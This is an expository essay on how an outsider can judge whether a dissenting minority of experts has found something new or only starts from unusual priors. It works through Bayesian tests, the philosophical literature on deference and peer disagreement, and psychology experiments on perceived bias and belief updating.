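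*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also doubts that dependent opinions are worthless. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses her objection using the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying seems to be some evidence that her answer is correct.

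Barnett replies that the evidence comes from Chad's check, not his agreement. If Chad had checked on Beth and then missed the exam because he was ill, an onlooker who knew this would have just as much reason to trust her. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. This seems right, and it fits Goldman's condition. Followers who chose their guru carefully are less likely to follow one who tends to be wrong, so the fact that they follow this one is some evidence for what he teaches.

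### Six tests

Suppose a dozen engineers say that a large dam will fail within ten years, and most other engineers disagree. An outsider could ask six questions about the dozen.

| Test | What new considerations predict | What odd priors predict |
|---|---|---|
| Do competent newcomers change their minds on studying the case? | Many do | Few do, except those who began with similar assumptions |
| Did the belief track the evidence over time? | Members held ordinary views until they met the consideration | Members held the belief before they had the evidence |
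| Did people reach it independently? | People with different training arrived by separate routes | It spread by personal contact, or among people of one type |
| Is the group odd on unrelated questions? | No more than other people | Yes, often in the same direction |
| Can critics state the argument and answer it? | Many cannot | They can, and they reject a particular premise |
| Does the group's view predict better? | Yes, on related questions | No |

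Each answer has its own likelihood ratio, but multiplying the six ratios together would be wrong because the answers aren't independent. For example, if the group appeals mainly to anxious people, that alone could affect the answers to the first, third and fourth questions.

### Whether newcomers change their minds

Suppose ten competent engineers with no stake in the matter study the group's case for a month. Each has a 40% chance of being convinced if the group has new considerations, and a 5% chance if it has only odd priors. Each engineer who is convinced multiplies the odds in favour of new considerations by 40 ÷ 5, or 8, and each who isn't multiplies them by 60 ÷ 95, or about 0.63.

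| Converts out of 10 | Probability under new considerations | Probability under odd priors | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 59.9% | Odd priors, by 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 31.5% | Odd priors, by 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 12.1% | 7.5% | New considerations, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 1.0% | New considerations, by 21 to 1 |
| 4 | 25.1% | 0.1% | New considerations, by 260 to 1 |

An outsider who began at 20 to 1 in favour of odd priors would favour new considerations by 13 to 1 after seeing four of the ten people convert. This result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% would convert under odd priors. If 15% would, four converts are only about 6 times as likely under new considerations as under odd priors.

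The result changes even more if the engineers volunteered. Suppose each volunteer has an even chance of already finding alarming conclusions attractive, and that people who do convert 60% of the time under either explanation. The expected conversion rate is then 50% under new considerations and 32.5% under odd priors. The probability of four converts in ten is about 21% under new considerations and 22% under odd priors, so a result that favoured new considerations by 260 to 1 is now almost no evidence either way. A single convert would still favour odd priors by about 10 to 1. When people were already inclined to accept an argument, only its failure to persuade them is informative.

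People can also select themselves after opening the file, by staying or leaving. Suppose 80 engineers opened it, four converted, as a 5% rate predicts, and 70 of the others lost interest and left. An outsider who arrives later finds ten people still studying the dam, including the four converts. The converts may also have influenced each other. If three of them followed the fourth, then by Goldman's argument we shouldn't count those three. That leaves one convert among seven independent newcomers, which favours odd priors by about 2 to 1.

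The number of people who could have converted in each direction also matters. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed academic philosophers of religion about influences such as upbringing and education. She found that 17 had gone from religious belief to non-belief and 13 had gone the other way. These counts alone don't show that philosophy favours the atheists because, as Rasmussen (2022) points out in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, most of the respondents were theists. If, say, 100 of the roughly 139 respondents had begun as believers, 17% of the believers lost their faith and 33% of the non-believers acquired one.

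Looking at who converts can also help. If the group has a good argument, the newcomers who think hardest about it should convert at least as often as the rest. *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures* found that people who had left a religion were more reflective than others, while conversion to one was rare and unrelated to reflection. The relationships were usually small, so this is a weak sign. A better sign is a convert who was inclined against the belief, because inclination alone is unlikely to explain the conversion. Sceptics therefore have good reason to listen to such converts, and the column *Expert Disagreement* (2017) recommends experts of this kind to anyone who wants to be credible to sceptics.

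Observers discount some conversions. In *You can't trust an angry group*, Richardson and Keil (2021) showed people a class of ten students in which one student disagreed with the other nine about a test question. After a meeting, three of the nine joined the minority. Observers' confidence in the minority answer rose by 4.7 points on a 21-point scale when the lone student had been surprised by the disagreement and talked with the others. It rose by only 0.4 points, which was not significant, when the student had been angry and shouted. The observers apparently inferred that the others had given in without being persuaded. They were probably right, but jobs and friendships can also put pressure on people, and an outsider is less likely to notice it.

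Counting converts can also miss large changes in belief. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* remarks that people often start implicitly from a low prior and feel that others must persuade them to raise it. A newcomer who starts at 0.1% and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 ends at just under 5%. She has responded strongly, but a survey would probably record her as unconvinced. Comparing her odds before and after is better than asking whether she joined the group. Even then, a clever bad argument could produce the same four converts as a good one.

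### Whether the belief tracked the evidence

One sign is whether someone held the belief before seeing the evidence they cite for it. If an engineer thought a dam was safe until she saw last spring's seepage measurements, she probably learned something from them. An engineer who has warned about dams since he was a student may only have found new support for an old belief. Dated statements are the best evidence of when a belief began, since people easily misremember what they used to think.

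A person who grows more confident in a belief with each new report may be responding to the reports' sources as much as their content. Psychologists have often blamed biased processing of evidence when two people move further apart on the same evidence. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, uses models to show that this can also happen when both people follow Bayes' rule without such bias, because they trust different sources. In these models, different starting views of the claim can drive people apart only if they also have different expectations about the sources.

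For example, Alice and Bob are jurors who both think the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. A police report points to guilt and a DNA test points to innocence. Each juror assumes that a source is either always right or no better than a coin toss. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the police are reliable and a 20% chance that the laboratory is, and Bob thinks the reverse. After seeing the evidence, Alice thinks the defendant is 86% likely to be guilty, and Bob thinks 14%. Both responded to the evidence, and they disagree only because they trusted the sources differently beforehand.

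A steady record can mislead too, because someone who has said 10% for twenty years may have had nothing new to learn or may have ignored everything she heard. A sudden change doesn't prove that the new view is unreasonable. Carlsmith criticises people for failing to anticipate their own later alarm, but he adds that they shouldn't stay consistent with their past views at the expense of being reasonable now. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should admit the mistake.

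### Whether people reached it independently

If a hydrologist working from rainfall records and a structural engineer working from concrete samples both conclude, without knowing of each other, that a dam is unsafe, their agreement is strong evidence. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if both got the idea from the same book.

People who have never met can still agree just because they share a method or a temperament. Barnett imagines two methods for telling the sex of a chicken, each 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. Dawn looks at how the chicken moves its head, and millions of other people look at how it struts. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. Even if none of the millions has ever met another, they are no more credible than Dawn, because anyone who knew they shared a method could have predicted that they would all agree. Similarly, a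 hundred people of the same temperament could each arrive at a gloomy belief alone and look like a hundred independent discoverers.

In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. Ten identical experts who each decide for themselves are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they decide more autonomously. Wright found that the proof assumes the less autonomous group is no more likely than the more autonomous one to agree on a true claim, so all its extra agreement has to be on false claims. If instead the two groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses. Wright still values autonomy, but for a different reason, which is that it lets a group use more of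 its members' different skills and knowledge to criticise a claim.

This also means that a group whose members talk to each other can still pass the test. One expert may be able to rule out some of the alternatives and another the rest, so they can reach the truth only by combining what they know. The test depends on whether each would have rejected the other's argument if it had been bad. Members have some evidence that they would have if they can name arguments from their own side that they examined and rejected.

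We should ask the same question about the majority. *Expert Disagreement* says that most expert opinions are second-hand, because experts who have not read the key studies repeat what other experts say about them. If 500 engineers call the dam safe because they all trust one inspection report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses the worse possibility that a group is less competent than its individual members when they depend on each other.

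### Whether the group is odd elsewhere

Finding a flaw in the dam's drawings would give the engineers no reason to hold unusual views about vaccines or the stock market. A general tendency to expect disaster would probably affect their views on other subjects too.

Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* makes a similar argument against political partisans in the United States. Many of the issues that divide the two main camps are rationally unconnected, yet people's opinions on them cluster. To be justified in always taking her party's line, a partisan must suppose that her side is reliable on all these issues and therefore that the other side is worse than chance on all of them, which is hard to explain. A small group that differs from everyone else on many unrelated questions has much the same problem.

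The test fails if the questions only look unrelated. People who put unusual trust in long theoretical arguments may reach unusual conclusions about physics, animals and the far future that all depend on that trust. If the trust is justified, they could be right about all three. The test also risks circularity, because "odd" here only means different from the majority, and a group that is ahead of its time on three subjects will look odd on all three. Past odd beliefs that have since proved right or wrong are more useful than current ones.

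Critics sometimes point to the disreputable people who share a group's belief. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement counts against the belief only if they are more likely to hold it when it is false than when it is true. Someone who is wrong more often than most people, but still usually right, does not meet that condition.

### Whether critics can state the argument and answer it

An outsider can ask critics to explain why the engineers think the dam will fail, then ask the engineers whether the explanations are fair. If most critics get the argument wrong, they have not yet taken it into account, so their disbelief is little evidence against it. If a critic explains the argument well and says which premise she rejects, the two sides have found a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind. If they still disagree after sharing everything they know about that premise, different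 priors become a much more likely explanation.

Goldman's advice to watch who answers whom needs care when one side is small and dedicated. People who have defended a claim for ten years will have a reply to every objection a busy critic thinks of in an afternoon, even if the claim is false. They have also had time to collect arguments for it, while few people spend their careers looking for arguments that an obscure danger isn't real.

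Critics may have good reasons for not engaging. Someone who has heard many convincing arguments for extraordinary conclusions, nearly all of them wrong, can reasonably expect the next one to be wrong too, even if she never finds the mistake. People struggled for centuries to say exactly what was wrong with Zeno's argument that a fast runner can never overtake a tortoise, but they were right to reject its conclusion. However, critics who don't engage can't claim to have examined the group's case and found it weak.

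### Whether the group's view predicts better

Goldman uses an eclipse to show how a layperson can recognise expertise. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on the day will be able to tell. A person who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must have some knowledge or method that others lack, and a layperson can confirm this without understanding the method. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of thousands.

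Evidence from yes-or-no predictions accumulates more slowly. Suppose the group gives a 70% probability to each of ten events, its critics give 50%, and seven of the events happen. This favours the group's forecasts by only about 2 to 1. If 35 out of 50 such events happen, the ratio is about 60 to 1. A group that announces its successes and forgets its failures can easily appear to have such a record, so the outsider needs a list of predictions written beforehand.

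Good predictions also do not show where a belief came from, because a person whose odd prior happens to fit the world will predict well without having learned anything. This hardly matters for most practical purposes, since an outsider who knows the group is reliable can still use its forecasts.

Catastrophes that can happen only once are the hardest case. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another uneventful year is about as likely under a theory that predicts disaster as under one that predicts safety, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. That holds if the first theory predicts disaster only after some later threshold. But if it gives disaster a 5% chance every year, ten quiet years have a probability of only about 60%, compared with near certainty if there is no danger, so they are weak evidence against it. A group that warns of such an event can build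 a useful record only by saying beforehand what should happen first, such as new cracks in a dam before it fails, and only if its theory implies those signs and the critics' theory does not.

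## How far an outsider should defer to the majority

An outsider who has checked everything she can about a group may still not know whether it has found something new. She then has to decide how far to defer to the majority, which means moving her belief towards theirs because they hold it. Some writers say she should ignore her own impression almost completely, while others say she can trust it on questions the experts have had little reason to examine.

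In a hypothetical case, twenty researchers say that a soil fungus has a 30% chance of destroying most of the world's wheat within 30 years, and four hundred plant pathologists put the chance at 1%. Nadia, an engineer, reads the twenty researchers' report and finds nothing wrong with it. Based on the report alone, she would say 30%.

### Equals who disagree

In 2007 the philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen each defended a version of conciliationism, the view that epistemic peers who disagree should move their opinions closer together. Epistemic peers are people who are equally likely to judge the matter correctly. In Christensen's example, two friends mentally calculate each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally accurate in the past, neither has grounds for assuming that the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident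 in their answers.

Elga supported this by asking what would happen if you favoured your own view whenever you disagreed with an equal. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had usually been right and were therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

Suppose Viktor, one of the twenty, argues with Petra, a pathologist he regards as his equal. Averaging their probabilities of 30% and 1% gives 15.5%, but averaging on the scale of odds, by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, gives about 6%. "Meet in the middle" therefore doesn't specify a single answer. Sometimes the right answer isn't between the two estimates at all. Suppose two coins have both landed heads, and two people have each seen a different one. Each gives a probability of one half that both are heads. Once they exchange these figures, both can be certain, because anyone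 who had seen a tail would have said zero.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that conciliationism neglects the original evidence. Suppose Viktor and Petra have the same spore counts, which support 1%, and only Petra has read them correctly. Conciliationism would still have both move equally far. Kelly thinks that what they should believe depends on the spore counts as well as on each other's opinions, so Petra should move less. A conciliationist can reply that Viktor feels just as sure that he read the counts correctly. Kelly seems to be right about what the evidence supports, but his point doesn't much help Nadia, who can't read spore counts.

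Conciliationism may also require less of an outlier group than it seems to. Elga noted that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable. If Viktor thinks that most pathologists also misunderstand how fungi evolve, he won't count them as his equals, and conciliationism won't require him to change his view.

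### Strong modesty

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further. He holds that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equal, and less than that of someone better informed. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is still 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, who can't see the tree, would make the smallest error on average by saying 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because being Adam or Beatrice has no bearing on what kind of tree it is. If Adam then adjusted the figure towards his own impression, he would be counting that impression twice.

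The average of ten equally good, independent guesses typically errs by about a third as much as one guess, because averaging cancels random mistakes. The simple average of all 420 specialists' estimates for the fungus is 2.4%. Adding Nadia's estimate leaves it at 2.4%, even though this counts her as the specialists' equal, which she isn't. Lewis compares a layperson among experts to someone with a sundial who can also read an atomic clock.

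Nadia might answer that the twenty have data the pathologists haven't seen. Lewis accepts that this happens, but says that most people who think they have such evidence are mistaken. The experts may already know of it and consider it weak. He advises forecasting what the experts would believe after seeing the data, then discounting that forecast because people are partial to their favourite arguments. If the twenty publish and the pathologists hardly change their minds, Nadia should conclude that the data were weaker than they looked.

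The average depends heavily on whom she counts. If the 400 pathologists all rely on the same 20 people's assessment, then by Goldman's argument about followers she should count 20 opinions on each side, and the average rises to 15.5%. She must also decide which field the question belongs to. Lewis mentions someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests finding out whether people from one field changed their minds after talking to people from the other, but he concedes that choosing between fields draws the outsider back into the argument she was trying to avoid.

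Another question is whether Nadia may lower her opinion of an expert because of how he reasons about the disputed question. Strictly read, strong modesty forbids this, because it requires her to choose her experts before weighing their arguments. But if a pathologist turns out to have confused the fungus with a harmless relative, she has evidence that he is less reliable than she thought. If she may use such evidence, though, a partisan could dismiss every expert who disagrees with her by calling his reasoning bad.

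Strong modesty also seems to undermine itself, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject it. Lewis responds by exempting the principle from itself, which he admits is inelegant.

### Asking what trustworthy people would conclude

In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead instead recommends believing what a broad set of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Nadia would start near their present opinion, work out what she knows that they don't, and ask what they would make of it. She would use their ways of reasoning as well as their starting point, so she could end up disagreeing with what they now think.

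Beckstead wants to choose these people by signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as success in a competitive field, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. One of his rough guidelines is the top 10% of people with an Ivy League-standard education. He thinks it is a mistake to move halfway towards the view of one brilliant advocate of a strange idea, because most equally capable people, whom the listener hasn't met, reject it.

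He also gives people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping juice from a roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes. They then fed the child the rest of the liver, but didn't consider that part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the custom had a good basis that the villagers couldn't have explained. Similarly, a pathologist who gives Nadia a poor argument against the fungus may still have sound judgement from years of watching fungi fail to spread.

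Beckstead's practical test is to try to convince such people, which differs from beating them in an argument. The world's cleverest creationist could out-argue an ordinary student who believes in evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that someone could have beaten him whichever side he took. If Nadia gives the report to a dozen capable people from different fields and they move from 1% to 8%, she has good reason to move to about 8% herself. If she only imagines that they would agree with her, she is relying on her own judgement again.

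*Common sense as a prior* acknowledges that the test works badly where people won't consider arguments carefully, as in religion and politics. Beckstead thinks his method does not require its users to believe in God, partly because people who try hard to be right about the question seem to him more likely to be atheists. He admits that his reasons come uncomfortably close to "lousy contrarian excuses".

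### When experts have little reason to look

That admission bears on the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people can apply modesty selectively. Someone who defers to the majority about a fungus but finds reasons not to defer about God is using her own judgement to decide when to defer. She could cite the majority to dismiss claims she dislikes and ignore it when it is inconvenient.

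Yudkowsky's main argument in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about incentives. An amateur can't expect to find mistakes in the price of a heavily traded share, because anyone who noticed one could profit by trading on it, and the trading would correct the price. Many institutions have no such mechanism. The people in charge may gain nothing by fixing a mistake, or may be unable to fix it unless others act at the same time. Yudkowsky thinks an outsider can sometimes see that experts in these institutions are wrong.

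Suppose pathologists can get grants for improving next year's harvest but not for studying a possible collapse in 30 years. If they had studied the fungus, they might have dismissed the claim 95% of the time when it was false and 19% of the time when it was true. Their dismissal would then count against it by 5 to 1. If they never studied the fungus, they would have dismissed the claim 95% of the time either way, and their dismissal would be no evidence. Nadia should then believe what she would have believed without hearing from them. She has no reason to jump to 30%, since the pathologists' lack of interest does not make the twenty researchers any more reliable.

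Yudkowsky's best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He held that its policy before Shinzo Abe became prime minister had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth, and that he could know this without being an economist. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that the bank never carried out the policies he favoured. If so, later events could not have confirmed his judgement. He had also been reading economists who criticised the bank, so he was choosing between experts rather than seeing something they had all missed.

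*Book review* (2017), a discussion of Yudkowsky's book, points out that people who claim to detect such failures need decent evidence that they are above average. Lewis similarly tells anyone who wants to discredit the experts to ask "How are you better?" Even if Nadia showed that pathologists are biased, she would also have to be less biased than they are, by enough to outweigh everything they know about fungi that she doesn't. Lewis says that even the most admired contrarians seem to be right more often than chance but still wrong more often than right. Yudkowsky also warns that anyone who carelessly looks for broken institutions will find them everywhere, and that this is no better than being blind.

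### When a persuasive argument is no evidence

Nadia found the fungus report convincing, and so far she has treated this as a reason to take it seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that people in her position should. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and finding him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to them. He went back and forth until he read other writers of the same kind, who convinced him equally well even though their theories contradicted one another. He inferred that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history.

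Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and ignore arguments against it, even those he couldn't answer. Bayes' rule supports this, because if false arguments would convince him as often as true ones, his being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people are right to resist any belief that sounds weird, because otherwise a clever salesman or politician could talk them into anything.

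This weakens the test of whether newcomers change their minds, which relied on their being competent. Many are not, since some have learned to reject every strange argument and others accept nearly all of them. The table compares made-up figures for both types with those for the engineers in the dam example.

| Type of newcomer | Chance of converting if the case is good | Chance of converting if it is bad | Likelihood ratio of a conversion | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
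|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
| Guarded | 5% | 4% | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| Credulous | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 0.80 |

Ten refusals from competent newcomers favour odd priors over new considerations by 99 to 1, but ten from guarded people do so by only 1.1 to 1. A group's failure to persuade the general public is therefore weak evidence that its beliefs come from odd priors. Converting ten out of ten credulous people is also weak evidence, favouring new considerations by only about 2 to 1.

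An outsider could estimate which type a newcomer is by copying what Alexander did by accident. She could show the newcomer several arguments from the same field, some that specialists confirmed long ago and some that they refuted, and see whether the newcomer can tell them apart. Nadia could try this on herself. For a claim like the one about the fungus, the best newcomers probably come from neighbouring fields, since they can follow the technical case without having already taken a side.

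Alexander does not want everyone to be guarded. People without this defence are more likely to fall for quack medicine or worse, but he thinks only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong and spread the idea until more cautious people will consider it.

### Who has to prove what

If persuasive arguments are often worth little, an outsider might demand extensive argument before giving a strange claim any serious probability. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this demand of longtermists, who hold that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Some of their arguments rely on a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. When Thorstad questions this, some longtermists answer that even a 1% chance of it would make reducing the risk enormously valuable. He objects that they have not justified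 the 1%. He thinks the hypothesis is implausible before anyone has argued for it, so even a probability that seems cautious needs extensive argument.

He supports this by pointing out how easy such hypotheses are to invent. For example, someone could propose that everyone in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would put the probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Countless strong claims can be made about the far future, and most of them exclude one another. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so nearly all must be tiny.

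One of the philosophers Thorstad criticised replied that he had been explaining how to calculate with uncertain models, not trying to establish the 1%. He also objected that requiring extensive argument from only one side unfairly favours the other. People can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible before any argument, he said, and he found some of Thorstad's own assumptions extremely implausible.

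The critic is right that "implausible" already expresses a prior. Thorstad's counting argument doesn't avoid this, because it shows that most strong claims about the future must be very improbable, but not that this one is among them. Another participant in the dispute noted that people generally want to survive and may work to reduce risk, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. Still, part of Thorstad's case doesn't depend on anyone's prior. The strong versions of the time of perils can't be more probable than the least probable of the claims they combine, which include that risk will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and then stay low for perhaps a million years.

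The same approach can make the fungus dispute easier to resolve. Suppose the disaster requires the fungus to reach every continent, survive existing fungicides, and defeat attempts to breed resistant wheat, all within 30 years. Giving each of these four conditions a 74% chance, assuming the earlier ones have been met, makes the chance of disaster 30%, while giving each a 32% chance makes it 1%. Neither 74% nor 32% is obviously absurd, and the two sides can argue about fungicides without first settling who has to prove what. The method has its own bias, because a critic can always lower the total by adding steps, and a believer can leave out other routes to the same disaster.

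### Belief and investigation

These writers would give Nadia rather similar advice. They would tell her not to adopt the group's 30% merely because she found its report convincing, and to ask how reliable she is compared with the pathologists, since experts can often be wrong and still be more reliable than she is. Lewis and Beckstead would both have her find out whether capable people change their minds when they see the group's argument. Yudkowsky would put less weight on the pathologists' silence if they had no reason to study the matter, and Lewis also accepts that expertise can be patchy. They disagree most about what she should do if the experts have seen the argument and haven't changed their minds, but still seem wrong to her.

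Lewis also separates what a person thinks "by my lights" from what she believes after taking account of others' views. Viktor can say that the evidence looks to him like 30%, but that he would bet at 3% because so many competent people disagree. Lewis recommends publishing the personal figure. When people publish only their adjusted beliefs, the earliest opinions count more than once. Suppose Beatrice sees Adam's 80%, moves from 40% to 60%, and announces only the 60%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, then averages the three figures and gets 60%. If Beatrice had announced her original 40%, he would have got 53%.

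The distinction also allows people to work on ideas they think are probably wrong. Lewis admits that if everyone deferred and nobody examined the evidence, no one would discover anything. Many philosophers hold that a rational person must regard her own standards as among the most reliable available to her. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that she need not in some groups, such as juries, where people of limited ability work together. Beckstead thinks someone with a great but unconventional idea should at least be able to persuade a fair number of capable people that it is worth trying, which is a much lower standard than persuading them it is true.

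How much lower depends on the stakes. Suppose a $10 million study would show whether the fungus is dangerous, and an early warning would prevent $50 billion of damage if it is. At Nadia's 2.4%, the study is worth about $1.2 billion on average. It would pay for itself at any probability above 0.02%, so the pathologists should want it too, even though they are 99% sure that the twenty are wrong. But Thorstad's point about invented hypotheses also applies here. A funder who paid to study every alarming idea would soon run out of money, and she can't rank the ideas without estimating their probabilities.

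Having an expert read the case for an unusual belief is cheaper than fieldwork, and Lewis passes on a suggestion for making the reading a fair test. A believer and a sceptic choose an expert who has not yet seen the case and who they agree can tell a good argument in that field from a bad one. They then hire her to read it. If she moves substantially towards the believer's view, the sceptic pays her fee. Otherwise, the believer does.

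## Experiments on the biases in judging other people's beliefs

To decide how far to trust the experts, or whether a small group merely has odd priors, an outsider has to judge how other people think. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this. Most participants were students or online volunteers who judged trivia or political questions. The experiments are therefore a guide to which mistakes to expect in a dispute about catastrophe, but not to their size.

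### Explaining why someone disagrees

In 1996, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described what they called naive realism, the tendency of people to assume that they see the world as it is and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree with them. When someone disagrees, people tend to think that the other person is uninformed, reasons badly or is biased. They are less likely to suppose that the other person started from a different but reasonable prior, or has thought of something they themselves have missed.

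In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked Stanford students how prone they and the average American were to eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated themselves as less biased. Other students also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, which can't have been true of all of them.

In another experiment, students compared themselves with their peers on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that people commonly overrate themselves and asked how accurate their ratings had been. Of the students who had rated themselves better than average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Pronin attributes this to people looking for bias in themselves by introspection,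 which rarely reveals any, but in others by watching what they do and say.

*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) replicated this finding with 969 participants. They rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference for a psychological experiment.

Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, found that people saw more bias in someone the more that person's opinion differed from their own. This pushes most outsiders towards dismissing an unusual view, because it is far from theirs, and it pushes the few who hold the view towards dismissing their critics. The judgement of bias may sometimes be correct, since biased people do end up with strange opinions. But someone who takes disagreement as a sign of bias, and then ignores the disagreement because of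 that bias, learns nothing from the other person.

### Expecting the other side to come round

Two people can also misjudge each other because each expects the other to change. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Navin Kartik, Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen (2021) proved that when two people have different priors and both follow Bayes' rule, each expects new information to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to his own prior. Each expects more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

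Suppose Maya gives a claim a probability of 20% and Leo gives it 1%. Both will see the result of a test that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A positive result would raise Leo's probability to 8.3%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.1%. Maya thinks the chance of a positive result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, so she expects Leo's probability to average 0.26 × 8.3% + 0.74 × 0.1%, or about 2.2%. Leo thinks the chance of a positive result is 10.8%, and by the same method he expects Maya's probability to fall to 9.9% on average.

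| Accuracy of the test | Where Maya expects Leo to end, on average | Where Leo expects Maya to end, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 1% | 20% |
| 65% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 20% | 1% |

If they had started from the same prior, neither could have expected the other to move in any particular direction. Because their priors differ, at least one of them is likely to be disappointed. If positive results are as common as Maya thinks, her probability will stay at 20% on average. Leo expected it to fall to 9.9%, so he may decide that she is refusing to accept the evidence even though she has responded to it correctly.

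Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested the theorem on about 600 American adults recruited online. Participants estimated the probability that various statements were true, for example that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair. They then received a hint that was right either 90% or 65% of the time, and gave a new probability. A separate group of about 200 people learned the starting probability of some earlier participants and the accuracy of their hints, but not the hints themselves. They predicted those participants' average final probability, and could win $10 for a good prediction.

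Predictors expected almost no average change, as the theorem requires, when their own prior was within five percentage points of the others'. When the priors were further apart, predictors expected the others to move towards them, shrinking the gap by about 12 points with the less accurate hints and 17 with the more accurate ones. The hint's accuracy should have mattered more than that, but it made a clear difference only when the priors were more than 40 points apart, and it made none for three politically charged statements, such as one about how much the United States spends on foreign aid.

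Another group saw the hints and predicted how a particular person had reacted. A hint that is right 90% of the time should multiply a person's odds by 9. Agranov and Detkova's estimates imply that on neutral statements, people multiplied their own odds by only about 2.9, and predictors expected the same of others. On political statements, people multiplied their own odds by about 2.4, but predictors expected others to multiply theirs by only 1.9. Predictors also expected others to hold on to their starting beliefs more firmly on political statements than on neutral ones, but people did not. These results are tentative because there were only three political statements, and the difference between 2.4 and 1.9 could be chance. If the difference is real, it encourages people to dismiss the other side, because someone who thinks the other side won't respond to evidence has little reason to offer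 any or to ask what evidence they have.

Bayes' rule can't move anyone from a probability of 0% or 100%, but participants in the experiment who had claimed such certainty lowered their confidence to 63% on average after a contrary hint. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because when the researchers offered people with these beliefs a choice between a safe $10 and a bet that paid $11 only if they were right, about three-quarters took the bet. A critic who gives a catastrophe "zero chance" may therefore be easier to persuade than someone whose probability really is zero.

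### The death-penalty study

The best-known evidence that people misuse information to protect their beliefs is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Afterward, supporters said they had become more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents said they had become less convinced.

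Students also thought that the study supporting their side was better conducted. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that Lord and his co-authors did not object to this. Someone who reads a study claiming that a herb cures cancer should doubt the study before she changes her mind about herbs. Lord and his co-authors thought the students went wrong in the next step, when they discounted the unwelcome study because of their belief and then held the belief more strongly because the remaining evidence supported it.

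Later work suggests that such polarisation is less common than the study's fame implies. The original study asked students how much their views had changed, which people may not report accurately. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, one on capital punishment, and generally found that people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

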